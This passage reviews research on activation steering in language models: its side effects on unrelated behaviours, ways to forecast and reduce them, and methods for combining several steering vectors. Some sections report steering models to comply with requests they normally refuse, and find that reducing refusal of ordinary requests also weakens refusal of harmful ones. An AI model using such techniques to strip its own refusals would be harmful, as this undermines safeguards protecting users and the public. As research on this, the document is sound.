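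The study includes only a few samples of steered text. When a science feature was clamped, Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a girl who had a rare genetic disorder. When the SAE had been trained on data in which science always appeared with positive sentiment, the girl was also "brave". Pythia is too weak for such comparisons to mean much. Even without steering, one of its continuations repeats "the one who is" over and over. The researchers also acknowledge that their grammar produces a very narrow range of text and that they tested only four concepts, all with distinct categories. Formality, which comes in degrees, might behave differently.

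*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from Mueller's group, does score generated text. It covers concepts with many instances, such as animals and countries. For each concept, the researchers locate a region of activation space, steer neutral prompts towards random points in it, and check whether the model writes only about that concept and covers many instances of it. In four models, none of the ten methods consistently beat prompting. The benchmark tests whether the region belongs to one concept, but not whether steering also changes the tense or sentiment of the text.

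Spillover also appears in other studies that don't use probes. In the story experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, steering towards sadness also raised the model's own ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The similarity between two emotions in the model's ratings predicted how much steering one would move the other, with a correlation of 0.65. When the researchers grouped happiness with surprise and put the other four emotions in a second group, steering an emotion in one group had no average effect on the other group.

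Some of this may be a proper consequence of the change rather than a fault, since a sadder story is often an angrier one. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering models along one of two axes of cultural values also moved them along the other. In legal scenarios, the unintended movement was 0.52 times the intended one for a Llama model and 0.77 times for a Gemma model. These ratios correspond to selectivities of about 1.9 and 1.3, which are higher than any in the experiment with generated sentences, but that experiment counted many more values, while this one measured only one other concept. The two axes are also correlated among real countries, at 0.47, so some of the unintended movement may be proper here too. Tense and sentiment have no such natural connection, so a sentiment control that changes the tense is harder to excuse.

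Researchers may be able to screen out the features with the worst side effects before steering with any of them. Duan measured the side effects of 300 SAE features in each of four models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B) and tried to predict them from simple statistics, such as how crowded a feature's direction is by those of other features. On new text, the features predicted to have the fewest side effects did disturb fewer other features, relative to their effect on the output, in GPT-2, Llama and, less clearly, Gemma. In Pythia, that benefit was too uncertain to confirm, though the chosen features had more consistent effects from one text to another. The most useful statistics differed between models, so anyone who wants to screen features this way has to measure side effects in their own model first.

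## Side effects on behaviours nobody meant to change

Four concepts in generated sentences cover few of the behaviours people notice in a chatbot. A company that steers its assistant towards shorter replies will also want to know whether it still asks about unclear requests, admits uncertainty and explains its code. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 such behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they built a cross-effect table with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

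### Building the table

Each row took these steps:

1. Make a difference-in-means vector for the behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, and check that steering with it moves the behaviour's own score.
2. Find the widest range of strengths, from negative to positive, at which the text doesn't degenerate.
3. At five evenly spaced strengths in that range, have the model reply four times to each of 96 prompts.
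4. Have another model, Gemma-4-31B, score every reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly all on a scale from 1 to 4.
5. For each prompt and each measured behaviour, fit a straight line of score against strength. Average the slopes over the prompts and multiply by the width of the range.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the steered behaviour is concision, the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average scores for giving examples are 2.7, 2.4, 2.3, 2.1 and 2.0. The slope is the sum of each strength times its score, divided by the sum of the squared strengths, or −1.7/10 = −0.17. The strengths span 4 units, so the table entry is 4 × −0.17 = −0.68. This is the estimated change from the strongest push away from concision to the strongest push towards it. A user who starts from no steering and steers fully towards concision would see about half of that.

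The prompts create situations where the behaviours could appear. For example, "Book me a flight" is vague enough for the model to ask for details, and a message from a furious customer gives it an opportunity to show empathy. Vectors for 52 behaviours passed the check in step 1 on each Gemma model, and 47 did on Qwen. The other behaviours still have columns because steering may change them even though nobody has managed to steer them directly.

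### Many effects, one main axis

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed an effect too consistent across prompts to attribute to chance, or 22–33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20–0.25 points, though some in Gemma-3-4B were much larger. The method could not reliably detect effects below about 0.1 points, so there may be many smaller ones.

| Steered behaviour | Measured behaviour | Change in score |
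|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Taking initiative | +1.09 |
| Driving towards a solution | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Giving minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Using analogies | Simplicity for beginners | +0.89 |
| Explaining policies clearly | Punchy advertising copy | −0.89 |

Some of these side effects follow almost directly from the intended change. A minimal answer, for instance, has little room for examples. But pairs of behaviours that almost exclude each other in ordinary replies made up only 12–17% of the effects in the table, about the same as their share of all pairs.

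A single pattern, based on how elaborate replies are, explains about 64% of the variance in each table. Each steered behaviour has a number for how much it makes replies more elaborate, and each measured behaviour has a number for how much it responds to elaboration. Multiplying the two approximates the table entry. For instance, steering towards initiative brings more examples and more step-by-step explanation, and fewer punchy or minimal answers. The pattern accounts for most of the large effects, but when Ong and colleagues subtracted it, about half of the significant effects kept most of their size, and at least 80% kept their direction.

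The study tested several other explanations for these results. One was that any disturbance of the activations would change the scores, but in a small test with one random seed, random directions moved them by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. Another was that overlapping definitions could produce a dominant pattern, since a judge might treat "initiative" and "thoroughness" as nearly the same thing. But in replies without steering, the strongest pattern among the 67 scores explained only 9–10% of their variance.

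Length is harder to separate from the result. A judge may give longer replies higher marks for everything, so the researchers predicted each entry from the vector's effect on length and the behaviour's usual relation to length. These predictions explained 11–19% of the variance, and the main axis remained after the effect of length was removed from the judge's scores. Yet a vector's position on that axis correlated at about 0.93 with how much it lengthened replies. Steering towards elaboration makes replies longer and also changes what they contain.

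All the tables rely on one language model as judge. A second judge from another model family ranked a subset of replies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.93. Human review gave weaker support. A language model drafted ratings, one of the researchers corrected them, and the corrected ratings agreed well enough with the judge on only four of fifteen behaviours.

### Effects that differ by direction

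Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Both effects are possible because a more complete answer has more places for a caveat, while a model that keeps expressing uncertainty may cover less of the topic.

The earlier distinction between writing and reading directions shows how this can happen even in a linear model. Let $v$ be the vector that someone adds for a behaviour and $r$ the direction along which later layers respond to it. With two invented dimensions, take

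$$v_T = (1, 0),\quad r_T = (1, -0.5),\quad v_D = (0, 1),\quad r_D = (0.5, 1),$$

where $T$ is thoroughness and $D$ is disclosure. Adding $v_T$ changes disclosure by $r_D \cdot v_T = 0.5$. Adding $v_D$ changes thoroughness by $r_T \cdot v_D = -0.5$. Each vector raises its own behaviour by 1.

Researchers often check for side effects by computing the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. Here it is 0, whichever vector comes first. Any other symmetric measure, where $f(v_T, v_D) = f(v_D, v_T)$, has the same limitation because it predicts the same effect in both directions. A positive prediction is wrong about thoroughness, and a negative one is wrong about disclosure.

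Among pairs with a significant effect both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. All 39 of these opposite-sign pairs on Gemma-3-4B passed a stricter test that required both effects to hold up, as did 89 of the 90 that could be checked on Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 on Qwen.

Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects for behaviours left out of the fit, and 1% on Gemma-3-12B. The best of five variants explained 23%. Asymmetry in the side effects can't fully explain these low figures, because among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 74–82% had effects with the same sign in both directions. The best variant also differed between models, so choosing it requires the side-effect measurements it is meant to replace. A vector's cosine similarity with the model's refusal direction also did not show the positive relation to its effect on refusal that a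 safety check would need.

Cosine similarity does work in some cases. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) built emotion vectors for a speech model from recordings of ten speakers, and set a baseline for similarity by comparing vectors from half of the speakers with vectors from the other half. The two vectors for anger had a cosine of 0.65, but anger and surprise were almost as close at 0.60. The two for happiness had a cosine of 0.60, against 0.59 for happiness and surprise. The two for sadness were closer to each other than to any other emotion by 0.58. These margins separated the emotions that steering could produce from those where it went wrong. Cosine is bound to be informative when the vectors for two emotions are as similar as two estimates for the same emotion. However, about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from using the same speakers' voices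 for both.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

Filling in one cross-effect table takes about 128,000 steered replies. Ong and colleagues developed a cheaper forecast that uses the vector and no more than about 2,000 ordinary replies:

1. Collect replies without steering. Record the activations at the layer where the vector will go in and at another layer four or five further on, and have the judge score the replies.
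2. For each behaviour $j$, train a linear probe $r_j$ to predict its score from the activation at the later layer.
3. Fit a table of weights $W$ that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. Applied to a steering vector $v_i$, it estimates the change that the vector will have caused by the time it reaches the later layer.
4. Compute the forecast effect of steering $i$ on behaviour $j$ as $(W v_i) \cdot r_j$. A positive result means that $j$ should increase, and a negative one that it should decrease.

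This forecast uses the steering vector of the behaviour being steered and the probe of the behaviour being measured, so the predicted effect of steering one behaviour on another can differ from the predicted effect in the opposite direction. It can also predict side effects on behaviours that have no usable steering vector.

The researchers tested the forecast on behaviours whose measured effects they had left out of the fitting. For the tenth of effects it forecast to be largest, it got the direction right 68–78% of the time, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50–58% of the time. Cosine did nearly as well here, despite failing elsewhere. It got the direction right 66–75% of the time on its own top tenth, and the difference was within the range of chance in all three models. The new forecast has clearer advantages in covering every behaviour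 and in ranking a vector's side effects. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35–0.39 for newly steered behaviours, against 0.14–0.28 for cosine.

This method can't predict how many points a score will change by, and it is poor at identifying the largest changes. Only 25–34% of its top five picks for each vector were among the largest tenth of measured effects. A list of the behaviours that usually change most under steering did better, at 42–54%, but making that list requires a table of measured effects. The size of an effect depends mainly on how sensitive the measured behaviour is, while its direction depends on the combination of vector and behaviour.

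The main test also left out the 21–30 of the 67 behaviours that the probes couldn't read reliably. Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. Steering the model and giving the probes the true change in activations improved the forecasts only a little. Refitting the probes to steered activations raised the rank correlation for newly steered behaviours to 0.65–0.70, so probes trained on ordinary text misread steered activations to some extent.

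A company could use the forecast to choose which behaviours to test before releasing a steered assistant. The forecast can't replace the tests, because roughly a quarter of the directions it predicts are wrong.

### Turning the strength down

The simplest way to reduce side effects is to steer less strongly. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* compares 23 methods, including prompts and retraining, on two Gemma 2 models. It averages eleven measures of side effects, including fluency, mathematics, social bias and truthfulness. For methods with adjustable strength, side effects generally grew with the effect on the target concept.

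Every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt also caused more side effects. For instance, Heyman and Vandeputte's token-by-token method raised the concept score by 1.30 out of 2 on the larger model, more than the prompt did, but its side effects averaged 0.12 on a scale where 1 is the full range of a measure. This comparison gives all eleven measures equal weight, and methods that did badly overall sometimes beat the prompt on a single measure.

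Weak steering sometimes improved scores for unrelated abilities. Reversing the vector removed or reversed these gains, so they came from steering in that particular direction. Even welcome side effects like these are a sign that the control changes more than its own concept.

### Finding the least disruptive change

Another remedy is to keep the amount of steering fixed and look for a less harmful way to achieve it. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) does this with a method called COAST. Like spherical steering, COAST rotates the activation to a target cosine with the steering direction.

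Let $h$ be the original activation, $x$ the new one and $d$ the steering direction, all scaled to length one. The requirement is $d \cdot x = \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the target cosine. If $f$ is the direction of some other feature, the change in that feature is $f \cdot (x - h)$. The collateral damage is the average square of these changes over all the other features, which works out as

$$J(x) = (x - h)^\top\, \Sigma\, (x - h),$$

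where $\Sigma$ is a table of the average products of every two entries of $f$. COAST looks for the $x$ that meets the requirement with the smallest $J$.

If activations of length one are points on a globe with $d$ at the north pole, fixing the cosine with $d$ fixes the latitude. Spherical steering moves the activation due north to that latitude. COAST starts from the resulting point and moves east or west along the same latitude in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the damage fastest.

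In an invented three-dimensional example, someone steers for concision, $d = (0, 0, 1)$, from the activation $h = (1, 0, 0)$, with a target cosine of 0.6. The model has two other features, the topic at $(1, 0, 0)$ and bluntness at $(0, 0.8, 0.6)$. Bluntness lies partly along the concision direction, so steering for concision also raises bluntness.

| | Spherical steering | COAST |
|---|---|---|
| New activation | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0.74, −0.3, 0.6) |
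| Change in concision | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Change in topic | −0.20 | −0.26 |
| Change in bluntness | +0.36 | +0.12 |
| Collateral damage | 0.085 | 0.041 |

COAST disturbs the topic slightly more but avoids most of the change in bluntness, which roughly halves the damage. If the other features pointed evenly in all directions, no sideways step would help, and spherical steering would already give the best point.

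Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so in practice Nguyen and colleagues compute $\Sigma$ from activations on a sample of ordinary text. This gives more weight to features that appear often or strongly in that text. An important behaviour that rarely occurs there gets little protection unless someone chooses the sample or the weights to include it.

The researchers tested COAST on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They steered the models towards complying with requests they normally refuse, and measured the damage on six short benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and truthfulness. At equal steering success, models steered with COAST were up to 20% more accurate than models steered by adding a vector. The results for COAST and spherical steering were much closer. The figures below are averages over steering angles from 0° to 180°.

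| Model | Steering success, spherical | Steering success, COAST | Accuracy, spherical | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

Most of the advantage over addition seems to come from rotating the activation, with little added by the search for the least damaging point. Aparin and Gaintseva found that rotation did more harm than addition at high targets, but they compared the methods at equal angles rather than at equal success. COAST slowed the models by only 0.9–4.0%.

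Nguyen and colleagues report correlations beyond −0.9 between damage and accuracy on all six benchmarks in the Qwen model, as evidence that $J$ measures real harm. But they got these correlations by varying the steering strength, which makes damage rise and accuracy fall together. Almost any measure of how far the activation has moved would show a similar correlation. A better test would compare vectors that move the activation equally far but differ in $J$.

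### Safety behaviours

General benchmarks can also miss side effects on how a model treats its users. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models to reduce hallucination, reduce bias or suppress refusal. They then measured the effects on 18 datasets in nine areas, including reasoning, honesty, moral judgement and social behaviour. Their summary score, entanglement, is the typical size of the change on the datasets outside the steered area:

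$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n} \left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2},$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ without steering. A summary like this can hide concentrated harm. If steering lowers one of 16 scores by 40 percentage points and leaves the rest alone, entanglement is 0.1, the same as if all 16 had changed by 10 points.

Steering did little harm to reasoning, but it worsened social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation, by as much as 76%. Steering against hallucination also shifted the models' political views, which a test of factual accuracy would not measure. The shift ranged from 25% to the right to 28% to the left, depending on the model.

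Side effects also depend on the method used to make the vector. Siu and colleagues tried two methods for reducing claims that Llama-3.1-8B can't support. A vector made from the main direction of variation in the activations also made the model contradict supplied documents less, while one made from pairs of multiple-choice answers made it contradict them more. Test results for one "anti-hallucination" vector therefore don't apply to another.

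Two precautions reduced the side effects. One was to discard any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. The other was to steer only when the model's activations resembled those from prompts that need steering. This often preserved the intended effect with less entanglement, but it worked poorly for bias, probably because questions that reveal bias look much like ordinary ones.

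A control can pass all the usual tests and still fail on unusual inputs. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, therefore divide specificity, their term for selectivity, into three parts. One of their examples is steering a model to trust a supplied document when it conflicts with what the model learned in training:

- General specificity means that the model still writes fluently and does as well on unrelated tasks.
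- Control specificity means that it keeps a closely related ability, here answering correctly from memory when there is no document.
- Robust specificity means that it keeps its related good behaviour on unusual inputs, here by not being misled by an irrelevant or deceptive document.

Steering made the models more faithful to the documents they were given and largely preserved fluency, general ability and answers from memory. But it also made them more likely to follow irrelevant or misleading documents. Steering applies the same fixed push towards relying on a document whether or not the document is relevant and accurate.

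Steering that looks harmless, such as making a model less likely to refuse ordinary requests, can also make it less likely to refuse harmful ones. Goyal and Daumé found that scores on general knowledge and arithmetic tests mostly stayed about the same in such cases, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

A change of language can also expose side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* steered its 2-billion-parameter model using English training examples, then gave it instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows the results for difference-in-means vectors and a written prompt, on scales from 0 to 2.

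| Change from no steering | Vector, English | Vector, other languages | Prompt, English | Prompt, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in concept | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Loss of relevance | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Loss of fluency | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The vector's effect on the concept carried over fully to other languages, but its damage to relevance and fluency more than doubled. A developer who checked only for the concept would have concluded that the vector worked equally well in every language.

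## Using several steering vectors at once

A company that steers its assistant towards shorter replies may also want them to sound expert. The simplest way to get both is to make a vector for each quality, multiply each by its strength, and add them to the same activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2.$$

### Angles and lengths

How much two steering vectors help or hinder each other depends partly on the angle between them. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured these angles for five tones of voice at layer 14 of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The vectors for "concise" and "expert" pointed partly in opposite directions (cosine −0.45), while those for "casual" and "empathetic" overlapped (cosine 0.46).

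If both vectors have length one and strength 1, the component of their sum along either of them is $1 + \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. This is the net push toward each quality.

| Pair | Cosine | Net push on each | Strength for a net push of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and expert | −0.45 | 0.55 | 1.82 |
| Two vectors at right angles | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Casual and empathetic | 0.46 | 1.46 | 0.68 |

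A user can restore the lost push by raising both strengths, as the last column shows, but this will make the text worse. The squared length of the combined vector is then $2/(1+\cos\theta)$, which is 3.6 for the concise and expert pair and 2 for vectors at right angles. The damage from a small push grows roughly with the square of its length, so the opposed pair would do about 1.8 times as much damage as the pair at right angles.

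Unequal lengths make this worse. In a second set of vectors, for personality traits, the longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7, and which trait had the longest vector varied with depth. Suppose two vectors have lengths of 2.8 and 1 and a cosine of −0.45. Adding both gives a net push along the shorter one of 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26, so a user who asks for both qualities gets less of the one with the shorter vector than with no steering. Rescaling every vector to length one prevents this, but the user must then test how strongly each quality responds.

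All this describes only the geometry of the vectors. Later layers may respond to directions other than the ones researchers add, so a net push of 0.55 doesn't mean that replies become 55% as concise.

### Overshoot and dampening

Simply adding steering vectors together makes the model's output incoherent once there are enough vectors at enough layers. *GEMS* (Deng, 2026) attributes this to two causes: the combined vectors push activations outside the range seen in training, and vectors that are not orthogonal weaken one another.

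Deng made vectors for empathy, accountability and minimalism by subtracting the activations for one neutral request from those for three statements of principle. Adding all three vectors at 12 consecutive layers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, at a strength of 0.3, raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 15 to about 80,000. At a strength of 0.5, activations grew to 3.4 times their usual length. The probability of the most likely next token in a test prompt fell from 43% to 11%.

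Deng measured dampening by the cosine similarity between the final activation and each vector. It was 0.64–0.66 when the vectors acted alone and 0.38–0.43 when all three acted together, a loss of 34–43%. This is odd because the three vectors point in similar directions, with cosines of 0.74–0.87, so by the simple arithmetic above they should reinforce one another. Deng attributes the loss to the part they share, which builds up and overwhelms what is distinctive in each.

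That explanation seems too weak to account for a loss this large. The sum of three unit vectors with such cosines has a cosine of 0.91–0.96 with each of them, which explains a loss of only 4–9%. The sum is also nearly three times as long as a single vector, and Deng measured the loss at a strength where the text had already collapsed. Much of the apparent dampening may therefore be another effect of overshoot.

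Deng's remedy changes only what each layer's attention step adds to the running total, keeps the length of that addition fixed, removes the overlap between the vectors, and steers most strongly in the middle of the chosen layers. Removing parts of the remedy shows which ones matter. The arithmetic results in the table come from a version of the model trained to follow instructions, and the perplexities come from the base version.

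| Version | Problems solved, out of 50 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46 | 14.8 |
| Full remedy | 49 | 15.2 |
| Overlap left in | 46 | 15.5 |
| Same changes made to the whole activation | 2 | not measured |
| Plain addition | 2 | 25,173 |

Removing the overlap between the vectors hardly affects whether the model still works, but it changes the balance between the three directions. With the overlap removed, the change due to steering at layer 30 had components of 0.70, 0.41 and 0.42 along three perpendicular directions built from the vectors. With the overlap left in, the components were 1.34, 0.33 and 0.45, so the first nearly doubled and the other two changed much less.

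The model may also have kept its ability to do arithmetic because the steering was weak. Deng's weights of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04 tilt the attention step's output by less than 9 degrees. The evidence that such a small tilt still steers the model is some sample texts and a vocabulary test. With all three vectors active, words typical of a vector became more likely on 70–88% of prompts in five of six cases. In the sixth, empathy, they became more likely on 58% of prompts, which could be chance.

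### A layer for each vector

Experiments disagree on whether simply adding steering vectors together works at usable strengths. Ghasemi and colleagues recount that in 2024, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots found it "largely unsuccessful" for several behaviours. According to *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the 2024 study also found that one merged vector works less well than several separate ones used simultaneously. Stolfo and colleagues later combined two instructions successfully by adding their vectors at different layers, though only in one model and on few prompts.

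In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) suspected that the failures came from badly chosen layers and strengths. They tested each vector alone at four layers and five strengths, then combined the vectors using the best settings for each. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, the vector for the reply's language was applied at layer 6 and the one for concision at layer 14. They asked 70 questions in English and steered towards short answers in another language. The score was the harmonic mean of three measures: whether the reply was in the right language, how much shorter it was, and whether it answered the question.

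Kang and colleagues conclude that adding vectors together works when each has its own layer and strength, but their evidence comes mainly from a pair other than language and concision. In all four models, steering for language and concision generally scored lower than a prompt asking for both, and results varied widely between languages. In one example they present as a success, the steered Llama model was asked how vaccinations work and what herd immunity is, and it produced one short line of ungrammatical German that didn't mention herd immunity.

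They blame a slight overlap between the language and concision vectors at late layers, but they added neither vector there. Their measure of concision may explain some of the variation. It compares the number of tokens in the steered reply with the number in an unsteered one, which would normally be in English. Some languages need more tokens for the same content, so an equally brief reply in those languages gets a lower score. This can't explain why prompting did better, since it lowers the scores of prompted replies too.

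Two steering vectors still combine when they are added at different layers. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so much of a vector added at layer 6 is probably still present at layer 14. The benefit of using separate layers is that each vector can be added where it works best alone.

### Warm but not flattering

Adding steering vectors together sometimes causes problems because one of the vectors already had a side effect. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) wanted a therapy chatbot that would be warm without flattering the patient. They steered the model away from flattery and towards warmth, and measured how often it preferred the answer showing each trait.

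| Steering | Flattery | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Away from flattery | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Towards warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, by plain addition | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, by their method | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Ogasawara and colleagues describe the plain sum as a case of interference. For warmth, though, the two vectors combined almost exactly as they should. Adding their separate effects in log-odds predicts 30.5%, and the measured figure is 30.0%. The problem is that steering away from flattery removes a great deal of warmth, and the warmth vector is too weak to put it back. (For flattery, the sum predicts 45% against a measured 51.5%, so there is some real interference.)

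Their method sets the concepts instead of pushing them. Setting two overlapping concepts one after the other fails, because the second step disturbs the first. Take two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.87, as Ogasawara and colleagues found for seeking power and coordinating with other AIs, and an activation with no component along either:

1. Set the first component to 1 by adding the first vector. The second component is now 0.87.
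2. Set the second component to −1 by adding −1.87 times the second vector.
3. The first component is now 1 − 0.87 × 1.87 = −0.63, so the first concept has ended up on the wrong side.

To avoid this, they write each activation as an amount $a$ of the first vector, an amount $b$ of the second, and a remainder:

$$x = a\,u_1 + b\,u_2 + r.$$

They then set $a$ and $b$ to their targets together, so the order no longer matters. They call this orthogonalizing the vectors, but the vectors don't change. Raising $a$ still adds $u_1$, including its overlap with $u_2$, and later layers still receive that overlap. Deng's remedy, by contrast, removes the overlap from the vectors.

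Ogasawara and colleagues measured how much one trait's score varied as they turned the other trait's control up and down. For pairs with large overlaps, the variation was 1.51 with plain addition and 0.83 with their method, so the other control still affected the score. When they set the traits one after the other, the variation was 0.98 for the trait they set first and 0.36 for the one they set last.

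Most of the gain probably comes from setting the concepts rather than separating them. The vectors for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness have a cosine of only 0.03, so there is almost nothing to separate. Even so, the variation for wealth-seeking fell from 0.57 to 0.22 with the new coordinates, and to 0.21–0.23 without them.

### One turn towards several targets

Ghasemi and colleagues replace addition with a rotation. Turning an activation towards one concept while keeping its length works well up to a point, as earlier experiments showed, but separate turns towards several concepts can undo one another. Their method, ORBIT, makes a single turn at each of many points in the network:

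1. Find a difference-in-means direction for each quality, and a second axis for the largest remaining variation between its paired examples.
2. Combine all the axes into one shared subspace, and split the activation into a part inside it and a part outside.
3. Check the activation's component along each quality's direction. Skip the quality if the component is zero or positive, and otherwise use its size as the quality's weight.
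4. Add up the directions with these weights to get a target, and turn the inside part until it points at the target.
5. Put the outside part back unchanged.

None of this requires training, and users can add a quality without redoing the others. The main version also shifts the activation slightly after rotating it, because rotation has little effect when the activation has almost no component in the shared subspace.

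A joint turn can't make opposed directions compatible. Suppose an activation's component is −3 along "concise" and −1 along "expert", and the cosine between the two directions is −0.45. The target is three times the "concise" direction plus the "expert" direction, so its component along "expert" is 1 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.35. The activation ends up pointing firmly towards concision and still slightly away from expertise.

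On the smallest Llama model, ORBIT raised the intended qualities more than plain addition did. The table shows the average rise, in points out of 10, as scored by a language model.

| Qualities steered at once | Tones, addition | Tones, ORBIT | Traits, addition | Traits, ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.95 | 2.31 | 1.26 | 2.56 |
| Two | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 2.27 |
| Three | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 1.83 |

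ORBIT keeps most of its effect when it steers several personality traits at once, but loses three quarters of it with three tones. With three tones, the one that did worst also dropped by about a point under either method, a loss the averages don't show.

The gain was very small for the opposed pair, concision and expertise. ORBIT raised concision from 5.75 to 6.38 and expertise from 7.50 to 7.69, while adding separate rotations together raised them to 6.06 and 7.63. Raising "casual" while lowering "expert" worked far better. Casual rose from 1.5 to 8.2 and expert fell from 7.3 to 1.4, though coherence also fell, from 95 to 84 out of 100. Casual writing seldom sounds expert, so each change helps the other, whereas a brief reply must leave out much of what would make it sound expert.

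#### Conceptors

A conceptor describes the whole spread of activations for a quality, where a steering vector uses only an average. If $R$ holds the average product of every two entries of those activations, and $I$ is the matrix that leaves every activation unchanged, the conceptor is

$$C = R\,(R + a^{-2}I)^{-1}.$$

Multiplying an activation by $C$ mostly preserves its components in directions where the examples have large components, and shrinks the rest. The number $a$ sets the boundary between large and small. With $a = 1$, the activation's component keeps 90% of its size in a direction where the examples have a mean square of 9, and 10% where the mean square is 1/9.

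Two conceptors combine through a formula that works like a logical "and", $(C_1^{-1} + C_2^{-1} - I)^{-1}$. The combination keeps a direction at 82% if both conceptors keep it at 90%, but at just under 10% if one keeps it at 90% and the other at 10%. It therefore preserves what two qualities share and suppresses what only one has, which suits overlapping qualities better than opposed ones. Ghasemi and colleagues did not test conceptors, and the larger comparison below does not include them.

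### Learned gates

The most successful remedy keeps the vectors and learns how strongly to apply them. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, give each vector a gate at every layer. The gate computes the strength from the current activation:

$$\alpha = w \cdot h + b, \qquad h' = h + \alpha d,$$

where $d$ is the steering direction, of length one, and training chooses $w$ and $b$. This covers both kinds of control from the start of this report. If $w$ is zero, the gate always adds the same amount, which is an ordinary push. If $w = -d$, the new component along $d$ is always $b$, which is setting. Training can choose anything in between, or make the strength depend on some other feature of the text.

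The researchers trained the gates on replies that show the desired quality, adjusting them to make those replies more probable. For two qualities, they compared three procedures:

- Separate gates learn alone, and meet only when the model is in use.
- Gates in sequence learn one after the other. The first stays fixed while the second learns with both active.
- Joint gates start from the separate ones and then learn together, with both active.

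The experiments combined nine languages with behaviours such as formality, humour and step-by-step reasoning, and covered 126 pairs and nine models. The scores are out of 100 and combine the language, the behaviour and the relevance of the reply.

| Method | All languages | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint gates | 82.5 | 82.5 | 79.7 |
| Gates in sequence | 78.3 | 81.8 | 74.2 |
| Prompt | 72.4 | 73.3 | 69.2 |
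| Separate gates | 64.8 | 71.2 | 57.7 |
| Plain addition | 49.6 | 70.6 | 26.5 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 | 77.9 | 22.4 |

Gated vectors beat prompts in seven of the nine models when used one at a time, but fell behind prompts when used in pairs without further training. Each gate had learned its strengths from activations that no other vector had altered, but in a pair it received activations that the other vector had changed. Training the second gate with the first one active recovered most of the loss.

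ORBIT's low average seems to contradict the original ORBIT results, but the scores by language suggest a partial explanation. ORBIT beat both prompts and plain addition when the target was English, but failed badly in Arabic and Japanese. Rotating an activation without changing its length may be too weak to make a model switch to a language it wasn't going to use. The tones and traits that Ghasemi and colleagues tested don't require such a switch.

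Joint gates also reduced accuracy less than plain addition did. In two Llama models, average accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with joint gates and 41.6% with plain addition.

One reason may be that plain addition overshoots. Gurgurov and colleagues used a prompted model as the standard for natural behaviour and measured how far each method's activations were from that model's along the steering directions. For combined controls, the average distance was 10.6 with plain addition, compared with 8.9 without steering and 4.4 with joint gates.

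After joint training, the two gates were more strongly active together, and they had the same sign at only 39% of points, down from 71%. A negative gate pushes against its own quality, perhaps to cancel an excess from another layer or from the other vector. The length of the combined push also rose from 76.5% to 79.3% of the sum of the separate pushes' lengths. The researchers took this as a sign of less cancellation, but it may only mean that the pushes became less equal in strength. Two vectors at right angles give 71% when they are equally strong and 79% when one is about three times as strong as the other.

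Joint gates need separate training for every combination of controls, and 20 controls make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Training in sequence is more convenient for adding controls over time, because the existing gate stays unchanged. The comparison with prompts is also uneven, because only the gates were trained on examples of the combined behaviour.

### Right angles and independent behaviour

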